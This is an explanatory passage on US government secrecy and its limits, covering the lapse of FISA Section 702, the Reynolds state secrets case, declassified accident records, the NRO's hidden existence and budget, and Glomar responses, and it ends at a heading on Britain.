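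Officials also choose figures that help their case. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, as Michigan Public (2026) reported in June. That figure may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the intelligence the agencies could have obtained with individual court orders. Concrete examples would be more persuasive, but George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that while he understood the need to release them, he found it frustrating because they showed adversaries what the agency could do.

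Published surveillance statistics have helped keep the subject in front of Congress, and they may discourage careless searching now that every logged search adds to a published total. But they have been poor at uncovering misconduct. Government lawyers noticed the filter problem, the inspector general reported it, and a court ruled on it, while the published count of FBI searches looked reassuring.

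### What happened when Section 702 expired

The 2024 act extended Section 702 only until April 2026. As that date approached, the Trump administration wanted another extension without changes, while a bipartisan group of lawmakers insisted on a warrant requirement. Congress extended the law by ten days, and later to June 12. In *Keep Pushing*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the ten-day extension as more time to fight for reform.

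On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029, but on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. The House then rejected a short extension 218 to 198, and the law lapsed at the end of June 12.

Section 702's repeal did not stop the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law's transition rules, existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The court approved a new year of collection on March 17, 2026, so the agencies can continue until March 2027. Companies must still obey the directives they received and keep their protection from lawsuits. In 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired, the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued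 under that law.

Senator Mark Warner doubted that this would satisfy the companies. He told The Washington Times (2026) that phone and internet providers had warned Congress in 2024 that they would stop cooperating without the law's legal protection. So far they seem to have kept cooperating. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, but he still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not refuse to cooperate.

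The elections that month gave Democrats control of the next Congress, which will probably want stricter rules on searches about Americans. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA's director therefore urged lawmakers to renew the law before January, as did Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee (Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026)). By late November Congress had not renewed it, and Warner thought a renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill.

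If Congress lets the last court orders run out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target of surveillance inside the United States. It had 606 targets under such orders in 2025, so it could hardly move the 349,823 targets covered by the expiring orders to individual ones. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to replace the lapsed authority. Unless Congress or the president also required a count, surveillance under that order would be missing from the annual target figures, as the NSA's overseas collection is now.

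## What happens when secrecy covers an accident?

The public usually hears of a serious military accident within days, because wreckage and funerals are hard to hide, but the investigators' report on the cause can take half a century to come out. Such a report often describes both secret equipment and someone's mistakes, so officials who withhold it may be protecting the country, themselves or both.

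The leading American case concerns a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948. The ruling gave the government the state secrets privilege, the right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security.

### The bomber at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 took off with several civilian engineers aboard to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane exploded over Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people aboard. Chief Justice Vinson, in *U.S. v. Reynolds* (1953), counted six crew members and three civilians among the dead. Louis Fisher, a specialist in constitutional law at the Library of Congress and the best-known critic of the case, wrote in *The State Secrets Privilege* (2007) that five crew members and four civilians died.

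The widows of three of the engineers sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. Their lawyers also sent 31 written questions. One asked whether anyone had prescribed changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating and reduce the risk of fire, and the government answered no.

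At first the government relied on hearsay rules and a 1789 statute on how departments keep their records, and did not mention military secrets. In June 1950 Judge William Kirkpatrick of Philadelphia ruled that the report was not privileged. The government had described the engine trouble only as a drop in manifold pressure on engine number one, and Kirkpatrick thought it obviously knew more than that.

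After that ruling, the secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, formally claimed privilege. He wrote that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment, and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would not be in the public interest. The Air Force's top lawyer, General Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors about anything that wasn't classified.

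Kirkpatrick then ordered the government to bring him the papers so he could check them himself. Other judges had done the same. In *Cresmer v. United States* (1949), a judge read the Navy's report on a fatal air crash on Long Island, found no military secret in it and gave it to the plaintiff. In Kirkpatrick's case, the government refused. A Justice Department lawyer told him that the department head's decision bound the courts. Kirkpatrick therefore treated the Air Force's negligence as proved and awarded the widows a total of $225,000. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling in 1951.

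### When should a judge look?

In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three, without having seen the report. Vinson borrowed his reasoning from the right against self-incrimination. A witness can't fully prove that an answer would incriminate him without giving the answer, so judges accept the refusal if the circumstances make the danger plausible. Vinson proposed a similar compromise for military secrets.

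The head of the responsible department must first consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret for national security. If the circumstances show such a danger, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even alone in chambers. The judge probes the claim further when the other side has a greater need for the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to force disclosure.

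Vinson easily applied this to the widows' case. The plane had been testing secret electronics at a time of "vigorous preparation for national defense", so the accident report might well mention the electronics. The widows' need for the report looked weak because they had not accepted the offer to question the survivors, and nothing suggested that the electronics had caused the fire.

The offer of the survivors' testimony is the strongest point in the ruling's favor, though it was a poor substitute for the report. The survivors could describe the fire, but they may not have known what work the Air Force had ordered on the engines. Vinson also wrote that judges could not abandon control of evidence "to the caprice of executive officers". Fisher replies that a judge who accepts an official's word about a document cannot tell whether the official is being capricious.

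The Court sent the case back to Philadelphia. The widows' lawyers apparently did question the survivors. About two months later, the widows settled for $170,000, three quarters of what Kirkpatrick had awarded, without any judge having read the report.

### What the daughter found

Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died in the crash. In February 2000 she searched online for "B-29" and "accident" and found the website of a hobbyist who collected and sold military accident reports, including the one on her father's crash. According to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*, the Air Force had declassified the report in 1996, 48 years after the crash. The families apparently hadn't known.

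Loether expected to read about secret equipment, but the few mentions of it told her no more than the newspapers had printed the day after the crash. The investigators had written mostly about the fire and the flight. By Fisher's account, their report showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields to the engines or briefed the civilians on parachutes and emergency exits, and that the government's answer about engine changes was false. A book review in the Los Angeles Times (2008) noted that people already knew B-29 engines tended to catch fire.

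In 2003 the families asked the Supreme Court to correct its own judgment. In their petition, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004), they said that "the Air Force lied". The justices turned it down without explanation. The families then sued in Philadelphia for the difference between the award and the settlement, more than $1 million with interest. The district judge dismissed the suit, and the Third Circuit, which had sided with the widows in 1951, upheld the dismissal in September 2005.

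### Did the Air Force deceive the Court?

In *Herring v. United States*, the Third Circuit ruled without deciding whether the report contained military secrets. Judge Aldisert (2005) held that reopening a judgment for fraud on the court requires proof that an officer of the court intentionally committed a fraud that was directed at the court itself and deceived it. Perjury alone isn't enough. Aldisert held that the families had to prove at least perjury because they accused Finletter and Harmon of swearing to falsehoods, and a statement that can reasonably be read as true isn't perjury.

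The case then depended on what "its" referred to in Finletter's claim. The families took it to mean the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned, while the government took it to mean the airplane, whose engines the report discussed in detail. Aldisert thought the government's reading was more natural because people speak of an airplane's mission, not a device's. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in their brief to the Supreme Court in the 1950s.

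In a footnote, he listed details that might have interested a Soviet spy. The investigators had named the 3150th Electronics Squadron and noted that its work required an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. He added that if he had needed to decide whether these details were sensitive, he would have owed the government some deference, because hardly anyone could tell fifty years later which details a spy would have wanted.

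Government lawyers made a fuller defense in the Department of Justice's March 2006 brief, *Herring v. United States*. They argued that the report could have led an enemy to the secret equipment, which belonged to Project Banshee, an effort to build a pilotless guided missile. They also cited the district judge's finding that describing the B-29's faults and their remedies could have damaged national security in the wrong hands. This is plausible for 1950, when the Cold War was under way and the B-29 was still in service.

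Fisher reads the same record as a cover-up. He argues that the Air Force had been negligent, that its report proved this, and that the government claimed secrecy only after the judge had rejected its other reasons for withholding the report. He also thinks the false answer about engine changes gave the government a motive for keeping the report from Kirkpatrick, who would have noticed that the answer was false. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press likewise concluded that the declassified records showed the military's sworn statements were false.

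The Justice Department replied that officials could hardly have planned a lie to win a privilege for military secrets, because their main argument in 1953 was that the executive branch could withhold any document in the public interest. They had devoted only a few pages to military secrets. That counts against a planned test case on secrecy, but it also suggests that military secrets were not the Air Force's chief worry. The brief also acknowledged that the department knew of no sign that B-29 engine fires were classified at the time. A list of repairs can be more sensitive than the fact that engines caught fire, but the admission makes it harder to believe that Finletter was worried about revealing engine details.

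Nobody has proved that Finletter or Harmon set out to hide negligence. Worry about the missile project could explain why they would not give the report to the widows, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they would not show it to a federal judge in private. The most likely reason for that is the one their lawyer gave Kirkpatrick, that the government believed the decision was not a judge's to make.

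Government lawyers also defended the finality of old judgments. Judges have dismissed many cases because of secret evidence, and litigants could try to reopen any of them once the evidence was declassified. The argument is strong, but accepting it leaves the government with little to lose if an exaggerated secrecy claim comes to light decades later. On May 1, 2006, the Supreme Court declined to hear the families' case, as Fisher recounts in Nieman Watchdog's *The state secrets privilege is too easy to abuse*.

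### The privilege today

People sometimes confuse the state secrets privilege with FOIA's Exemption 1 because judges tend to defer to officials under both. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* defines the privilege as a judge-made rule of evidence for civil lawsuits. FOIA didn't exist when the widows sued.

| | State secrets privilege | FOIA's Exemption 1 |
|---|---|---|
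| Where it matters | Lawsuits over some other wrong, such as a death or a dismissal | Requests for agency records |
| Who wrote the rule | Judges | Congress, which relies on the president's order |
| Who makes the claim | The head of the department, after considering it personally | An official with classification authority |
| What the judge asks | Is there a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose secrets? | Did the agency properly classify the record? |
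| What the loser loses | The evidence, and sometimes the whole case | The record, though anyone can ask for it again |

The last row shows why the privilege is the harsher of the two. In Reynolds, the government sought to withhold particular papers, but it has since also used the privilege to end whole cases. In May 2006, for example, a judge ruled that Khaled El-Masri could not sue over his claims that the CIA had illegally detained him under its "extraordinary rendition" program and that he had been tortured.

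*What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases* (Trenga, 2018) lists 6 published opinions on the state secrets privilege between 1954 and 1973, 65 between 1973 and 2001, and 26 between 2002 and June 2008, or roughly 0.3, 2.3 and 4 a year. Robert Chesney, a law professor who compiled much of the data, still found that the Bush administration had used the privilege no differently from its predecessors, according to *Revisiting the State Secrets Privilege* (Aftergood, 2006). Counts of published opinions also miss claims that judges accepted without writing one. In 2009 the attorney general promised that senior Justice Department officials would review each claim.

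In *Testimony of Louis Fisher* (2008), Fisher urged senators to make judges read the disputed documents and to bar the government from using the state secrets privilege to shield illegal acts. He quoted William Webster, a former judge and former head of both the FBI and the CIA, who thought judges were better placed than officials to balance secrecy against justice. The bill before the Senate that year never became law.

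The Supreme Court ruled on the state secrets privilege twice in March 2022, and the government won both times. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret CIA prison, for use in a Polish criminal investigation. The European Court of Human Rights had already concluded that the prison was in Poland. The justices still let the government refuse to confirm the location, reasoning that confirmation from CIA insiders would carry more weight than press reports and could damage foreign partners' trust in the agency.

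A day later, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Court ruled on a suit by Muslims in California who accused the FBI of spying on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act includes a procedure for judges to review surveillance records privately, and an appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege in such cases. The justices unanimously disagreed, in an opinion by Samuel Alito, who had sat on the Third Circuit panel in the Herring case. They did not decide whether the privilege should end the suit.

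### Two accidents that FOIA opened

In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The crash made the news immediately, and the Air Force assured the public that the bombs had posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 2013, the journalist Eric Schlosser published a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, one of the national nuclear laboratories. Schlosser had obtained the memo through a FOIA request for his book on nuclear weapons accidents.

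Jones concluded that one of the bombs had gone through most of the steps that lead to a detonation, much as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Three of its four safety mechanisms had not stopped this, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. His memo criticized the weapon's design and contradicted the public reassurance. By 2013 it was little help to the people who had lived near such bombs in the 1960s.

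The submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England on April 10, 1963, and all 129 people aboard died. The Navy held an inquiry and told the public that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room, but it kept most of the inquiry's record secret. James Bryant, a retired submarine commander, asked for the record under FOIA and sued in 2019. In February 2020, a federal judge in Washington, Trevor McFadden, ordered the Navy to review the papers and release them in monthly batches. The Navy released the first batch that September.

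The papers gave historians the testimony behind the official account but did not overturn it. The biggest surprise was that the crew of another submarine, *Seawolf*, had reported hearing sonar signals and banging during the search. Some readers took these as signs of survivors, while others thought they came from the search ships, since the Navy had concluded that the *Thresher* broke up within minutes. McFadden's order dealt with the pace of release, so he did not have to decide whether the Navy had classified any page improperly.

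Requesters can also lose for reasons unrelated to classification. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) that the Air Force may withhold confidential statements to its crash investigators, because witnesses might otherwise not speak freely. Harmon had made the same argument about the Waycross survivors' statements. The concern is reasonable for flight safety, but it applies to the statements, not to everything the investigators conclude.

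### A drone strike in Somalia

Records of recent events are much harder to obtain. On April 1, 2018, an American drone strike at Buur, Somalia, killed a woman and her child. The journalist Nick Turse sued for the military's records of its review. The military released some of them but withheld information from its report of investigation, a six-page exhibit and a slide, all classified Secret, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Turse v. DOD* (2025). The report came from the Army's standard fact-finding procedure (Mulvey, 2025, *Court opinions issued Feb. 24, 2024*).

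The military's officials swore that the pages described the units, the mission, the rules of engagement and the tactics, and that enemies could use them to avoid or target American forces. Turse replied that officials had classified the pages to hide a violation of law, an error or an embarrassment, which the executive order forbids. He cited news articles and public statements for four claims:

- The woman and child were easy to tell apart from an adult man.
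- A second strike killed them as they ran from a pickup truck that the first had hit.
- The drone's operators were inexperienced and short of time.
- The military did not acknowledge the deaths for a year.

On February 24, 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ruled for the military and declined to read the pages. He wrote that overcoming the officials' sworn word was "a tough hill to climb". He also saw a sign of good faith in the fact that some of Turse's information came from records the military had released. That inference has some basis, since an agency intent on a cover-up would probably have released less. But it hurts requesters, because the released records they need to get beyond conjecture also count as evidence of the agency's honesty.

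The officials' reasons are also more convincing than Finletter's, since American forces still use such tactics. But officials could have withheld the report both to protect tactics and to hide mistakes, and Mehta could have separated the two by reading it privately. A report on an accident with a classified AI system in current use would probably get the same treatment.

### What gets a report out

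The age of the records matters most in these cases. The public got the Waycross report after 48 years, the Goldsboro memo after 52 and the bulk of the *Thresher* papers after 57, while the Somalia report was still closed after seven. It is hard for an agency to swear that releasing old records would help an enemy. The people responsible have also usually retired or died, so no one is left to resist release out of embarrassment.

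But someone has to look for an old record before the public learns what it contains. The Waycross report had been declassified for about four years when a victim's daughter happened to look for it. The Goldsboro memo was released because a writer asked for it, and the *Thresher* papers because a retired commander did. All three people had a personal or professional reason to persist that few others would share. Other accidents, with no author or determined relative looking into them, may have equally revealing reports that nobody has requested.

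A judge's willingness to read a withheld report can shorten the wait by decades, as *Cresmer* showed, but judges vary a good deal in this. Trenga, a federal judge in Virginia, interviewed 31 judges about the state secrets privilege and found that they differed widely on how closely to examine a claim and what to do if the sworn declarations didn't satisfy them. Judges with more experience, especially in national security cases, were more inclined to probe, as were those who thought agencies were habitually too secretive. The interviews can't show how often judges actually look at the documents, and the law allows them almost any level of scrutiny. Kirkpatrick was willing to read the Waycross report in 1950, but the Supreme Court's test gave the Air Force a way to stop him.

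## How long can a program's existence stay hidden?

The Air Force could hide the cause of the Waycross crash but not the crash itself. The government kept even the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, officially secret from 1961 to 1992, although The New York Times printed its name in 1971. American law mostly allows officials to keep refusing to confirm a program that newspapers have already reported, until one of them discloses too much in public.

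### An agency nobody could name

American satellite reconnaissance began partly in the open. President Eisenhower wanted the Air Force's satellite project, SAMOS, to stay unclassified except for its operating details and pictures. In *Out of the Black*, a history based on declassified documents, Richelson (2008) found an entry for satellite reconnaissance in the Pentagon's ordinary telephone directory for April 1961. Meanwhile, the CIA was running its own satellite program, Corona, in secret.

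On September 6, 1961, the Kennedy administration created the NRO to coordinate the two programs, and the whole effort became secret. The Soviet Union had recently shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Kennedy and his advisers feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if the United States discussed them openly. By that reasoning, the secrecy could work even if the Soviets knew about the satellites, as long as nobody pushed them to respond.

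Officials call a program's existence "the fact of" the program. They classify it separately from what the program does or costs, so they can admit that the program exists and keep everything else secret. A 1963 CIA memo classified the name of the National Reconnaissance Office as Secret and the existence of the program it managed as Top Secret. President Carter admitted "the fact of" photographic satellites on October 1, 1978, but the government took almost 14 more years to admit that an agency ran them.

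The name of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) got out several times before it was declassified. The New York Times mentioned it in 1971, but so briefly that no other reporter followed up. In 1973 a congressional report named the office by mistake, and The Washington Post ran a long article about it that December. For several years afterward, the Pentagon let its press office confirm, if a reporter asked, that the NRO existed and that a senior Air Force civilian ran it, even though the agency's existence was still classified.

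Until about 1980, the Pentagon's press office would confirm that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) existed. Then Abraham Wagner, who headed a small research firm in California, sent the NRO a "devil's advocate" paper on declassifying its existence that mentioned the press office's practice. The NRO's deputy director apparently circled that sentence, and afterwards the Pentagon stopped confirming the agency's existence. Richelson thinks the paper may have made the agency more secret.

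### Why keep a secret that is already out?

The National Security Archive's documents show that U.S. officials considered admitting to satellite reconnaissance in 1972, 1974, 1976 and 1977 and decided against it each time. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA in the early 1970s, worried about a "slippery slope", in which one harmless admission would lead to damaging ones. Officials also worried about how the Soviets and other governments would react. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1974, argued for openness that year, according to the Archive. He pointed out that officials who had to explain in public how the United States would check Soviet compliance with arms treaties could either break the secrecy rules or seem evasive.

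FOIA was another reason to keep the NRO secret, because nobody can usefully request the records of an agency that doesn't officially exist. When officials planned the NRO's declassification in 1992, they listed FOIA among their four "big issues", and the Pentagon drafted a bill to exempt the agency from it. Congress never received the bill, but the NRO later got permission to leave its operational files out of FOIA searches.

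Information can be classified only if an official expects its disclosure to cause damage. Memos written in 1979 for Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, concluded that the NRO's name did not meet this standard, but the Carter administration left office without acting on them. When Turner wrote an article for the journal Foreign Affairs in 1991, he still had to call the office the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency", for reasons he described as "difficult to comprehend".

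By 1992, more of the military was using pictures from the National Reconnaissance Office's (NRO) satellites, the Cold War had ended, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the government to acknowledge the agency. The Bush administration had also promised satellite images to environmental scientists, which made it awkward to deny that anyone operated the satellites, as Richelson told the Los Angeles Times (1992). On September 18, 1992, the Department of Defense acknowledged the NRO in a one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992). It gave the agency's mission and three officials' names, and stated that nothing else about the NRO was declassified. Employees still couldn't say where they worked, and were advised which entrances to use to avoid reporters.

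Helms was right that one admission leads to others. The government later released information about the NRO's organization, launches and older satellites. But officials chose to make each release, presumably because they no longer expected harm.

A memo from January 1974 shows that the government was protecting the knowledge of which press reports about the NRO were accurate. In it, a CIA security officer listed eight mentions of the NRO in the press. The articles were already public, but the government first released the memo with heavy deletions, which apparently covered all his comments on their accuracy. *History of NRO Security Breaches, January 7, 1974*, a page on The Black Vault, describes how the site's founder asked for a declassification review in 2019 and got everything except one name.

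### Corona and its 800,000 pictures

Corona took its first picture from orbit in August 1960 and its last in May 1972. A rocket launch is hard to hide, so the first flights had a public cover name, Discoverer. The CIA made a film about the program soon after closing it and kept the film secret for more than 20 years.

*Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (Ruffner, 1996), by a CIA historian, describes how hard it was to release even obsolete satellite images. By early 1994 a task force had concluded that releasing images from Corona and two related systems, Argon and Lanyard, posed no threat to national security. Other officials then asked how the United States should admit that it had photographed friendly countries for decades, and some feared that pictures of American territory would look like domestic spying. The hardest question was whether agencies could still refuse FOIA requests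 about newer satellites after declassifying the old ones. Lawyers decided that only the president could declassify a satellite system, and a conference that the CIA had planned for February 1994 did not take place until May 1995.

Vice President Gore, who had long supported environmental research, pushed the release through the White House. President Clinton signed *Executive Order 12951* (1995) on February 22, and Gore announced it two days later. The order gave the agencies 18 months to hand over the images. The government put the number at more than 800,000 at the time, and the US Geological Survey's catalogue entry, *CORONA Satellite Photography*, now gives more than 860,000. The newest images were not quite 23 years old, so the release came slightly ahead of the 25-year limit that Clinton introduced later that year.

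Today the pictures are mainly valuable as a record of the land. Gore noted that they covered the earth at least ten years before any country launched a satellite to study the earth's resources, so a researcher can compare a place in the 1960s with the same place now. The CIA's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995) also named environmental studies as the chief expected use. Gore credited the satellites with giving American leaders the confidence to negotiate arms control agreements, which the public could hardly have judged while the satellites were secret.

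Clinton's order covered only satellite pictures. Intelligence reports based on them stayed classified until someone reviewed them, and for the CIA's conference a team spent two weeks going through some 350 pages line by line. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), some experts were disappointed that the order left out the KH-8, a later satellite with much sharper cameras. The order is the only executive order that governs the release of satellite pictures under Exemption 1, so a requester who wants newer ones apparently can't rely on the general 25-year rule.

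### The building and the money

In August 1994, almost two years after the government acknowledged the NRO's existence, senators revealed that the agency was building a headquarters of about a million square feet near Dulles airport in Virginia. It had been under construction for more than three years, disguised as an office complex for Rockwell, a defense contractor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*. President Clinton, who had apparently not known about the project, declassified it, which let the Senate Intelligence Committee question officials in public.

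Dennis DeConcini, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, explained in the hearing transcript, *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), that the committee had known a building was going up but not what it would cost. In November 1992 the NRO told the committee's staff that construction would cost $175 per square foot but gave no total, so the staff multiplied that by 1.06 million square feet and got $186 million. In 1994 an NRO chart put the total at $347 million, and the figure was $310 million when the project was declassified. The NRO had put the money in the "base" of its budget, which held running costs that it didn't itemize.

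The NRO's defenders could fairly reply that Congress had been told about the complex. The Virginian-Pilot reported that in February 1990 the defense secretary and the CIA director had written to the committee about plans to seek more than $195 million for it over five years. Members of the House Intelligence Committee said they had received plenty of information, though they too criticized the NRO for not stating the building's cost separately. Martin Faga, a former NRO director, said his staff had briefed the Senate committee three years in a row. He told the Deseret News (*Cost of Spy Complex Shocks Senators*) that he could easily imagine members had looked at pieces of the budget and never seen the total.

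A review by the Pentagon and the CIA that November found that the NRO had not misled Congress and that the price was reasonable, but that the project lacked adequate supervision and the agency's reports to Congress were often unclear. The NRO's own account, *Westfields—Separating Facts from Flamboyant Headlines* (Moreno, 2015), relies heavily on this review, and its title shows that it favors the agency. The 1994 transcript supports much of the account, though, because DeConcini admitted there that "we should have asked more questions".

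The overseers had most of the information but didn't put it together. If this had been an ordinary federal building, a reporter, a rival contractor or a budget analyst might have done so, but secrecy left the job to a few senators and their staff. The committee's auditors eventually did it. Congress responded by requiring the intelligence agencies to list every construction project above $750,000 separately.

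It emerged in September 1995 that the NRO had accumulated over $1 billion in unspent money without telling Congress or its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995). Congress had been giving the agency money for satellites well before the agency needed it, a practice called forward funding, and the agency had let the balance grow. The reported figure rose to about $2 billion the next February and later to about $4 billion. The Pentagon took $820 million of the NRO's money to pay for operations in Bosnia, according to Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected*.

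The NRO had apparently done nothing illegal, but this time the officials in charge of the agency knew as little as the public. The public learned of both affairs because people with clearances found them and then talked to reporters, which was much easier once they were allowed to say the agency's name. No FOIA request uncovered either one. Reporters also covered the building far more than they had ever covered the satellites. Dan Glickman, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, thought this was because people can relate to a building more easily than to an obscure satellite system.

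### How "neither confirm nor deny" began

The American phrase for this kind of refusal comes from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA had built in the early 1970s to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 17,000 feet down in the Pacific. The cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes wanted to mine metal nodules on the seabed. Then burglars stole a document about the project from a Hughes safe, and garbled details reached the press. CIA director William Colby persuaded many prominent editors to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson broke it on March 18, 1975.

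Harriet Phillippi, a correspondent for Rolling Stone, filed a FOIA request for the CIA's records of its attempts to silence the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any. A trial judge read two secret affidavits and ruled for the agency. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *Harriet Ann Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) compared the CIA's reply to refusing to show her a classified page that read either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not".

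The appeals court in Phillippi's case ruled against the CIA, although Unredacted (2012) describes the outcome as a win for the agency. The court held that before the judge considered secret affidavits, the CIA had to explain its refusal in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible, and Phillippi had to be allowed to challenge the explanation. The court didn't decide whether the refusal itself was justified, and Phillippi accepted that such refusals might sometimes be proper.

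The CIA never had to defend its refusal to confirm or deny Phillippi's records again, because in May 1977 the Carter administration acknowledged the agency's role in the Glomar Explorer project. The CIA admitted having 154 of the documents she wanted, and released 16 in full and 134 with deletions. She sued for the rest and lost. In *Phillippi v. C.I.A.* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that Exemption 3 protected the withheld material because it might reveal the ship's purpose and how well it had done. The court rejected the argument that the purpose was already public. At different times the public had heard two plausible explanations, mining and recovering a submarine, and Time magazine had wondered whether the submarine story was a cover for something else.

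Today an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist only if confirming or denying it would itself cause a harm that a FOIA exemption covers. This refusal is called a Glomar response, after the ship. Judges review the agency's explanation under the same lenient standard they apply to any other claim that a record is classified. An agency must also give the response when it has no records, because if it did so only when it had them, the response would reveal that they exist.

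### What counts as an official admission

A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already admitted what the agency refuses to confirm or deny. As with other classified information, a leak doesn't count. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the NSA about its widely reported partnership with Google, an appeals court held that the news stories did not count as government acknowledgment, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013).

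Who makes the statement also matters. The courts have let the CIA refuse to confirm something that the government's personnel office had already disclosed, because one agency can't waive another's right to secrecy. But a statement by the president, or by an aide acting on the president's instructions, binds executive agencies.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won on this rule. In January 2010 it asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill particular people. The CIA refused to confirm or deny having any, arguing that an answer would reveal whether it had at least an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes. A trial judge agreed in 2011. The appeal, reproduced in FindLaw's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, depended on three public appearances:

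- In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told an audience that strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas were "very precise" and "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders.
- In January 2012 President Obama discussed drone strikes on al-Qaeda in a live internet forum.
- In April 2012 his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, confirmed in a speech that the United States carried out such strikes, and said that officials drew on the full range of its intelligence capabilities in deciding on them.

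In March 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for the ACLU. None of the three men had said that the CIA had documents or flew the drones. But Judge Merrick Garland found it impossible to believe that Panetta had vouched for the precision of the strikes without reading any documents about them. He refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

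The wording of the request helped the ACLU. It had asked about drone strikes by the CIA and the armed forces, so the CIA could admit to having records without revealing whether it flew drones itself. If the ACLU had asked only about the CIA's own drones, the three statements might not have been enough.

The ACLU got the CIA to admit that it had records, but gained little else. Garland expected the CIA to describe the records, but he left room for it to give very few details, perhaps without even numbering or listing them. After the ACLU narrowed its request, the CIA acknowledged twelve legal memos and thousands of intelligence products, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *ACLU v. CIA* (2015). The CIA withheld them as exempt, and the district court ruled in its favor in June 2015. The appeals court affirmed that ruling in April 2016, more than six years after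 the request. In a parallel suit in New York, however, judges ordered the release of a Justice Department memo on targeted killing and published it, with deletions, in 2014.

There is a reasonable case for treating leaks and official statements differently, because a leak can be wrong and a foreign government can ignore a newspaper more easily than it can ignore a president. But the rule also gives officials a reason to talk to reporters anonymously, since praising a secret program on the record can end the agency's right to stay silent about it, while the same praise given anonymously does not.

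### What size hides and what it gives away

A large program's existence is hard to hide because the people running it must deal with outsiders. The Glomar Explorer was too big to conceal, and Los Angeles County tried to tax it. To fight the tax, the government had to reveal that it owned the ship, abandoning its original refusal to admit any connection. The cover story that the ship was for mining also required a private company to hold secret papers, and a burglary at the company exposed the project. A large AI program would similarly need land, power and suppliers that outsiders could notice.

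The NRO's size, however, made its spending easier to hide. In a budget of several billion dollars, a $310 million building could be counted among running costs for years, and a surplus of more than a billion dollars could build up without the agency's supervisors noticing. A building is also easy to disguise with a cover story, since passersby have no reason to doubt a sign with a contractor's name on it.

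The headquarters revealed staffing figures of a kind the NRO normally withholds from requesters. In 1994, the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* reported that the building was designed for 3,500 people and was planned to house about 1,900 employees and 1,000 contractors. A federal statute still lets the agency withhold the number and names of the people who work for it, as well as its organization. The NRO cited that statute, along with Exemption 1, when it blacked out parts of 272 pages that it released to a requester under the current classification order.

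## Do other democracies let the public ask their security agencies anything?

Canada and New Zealand let the public request information from their security agencies, as the United States does. Britain, Australia and Germany leave their intelligence agencies out of their freedom of information laws, so the agencies can turn away any request. British law also exempts from disclosure what the agencies share with other government offices. This limits what the public can learn through requests about the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and shares its findings with national security partners.

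### Britain's two closed doors

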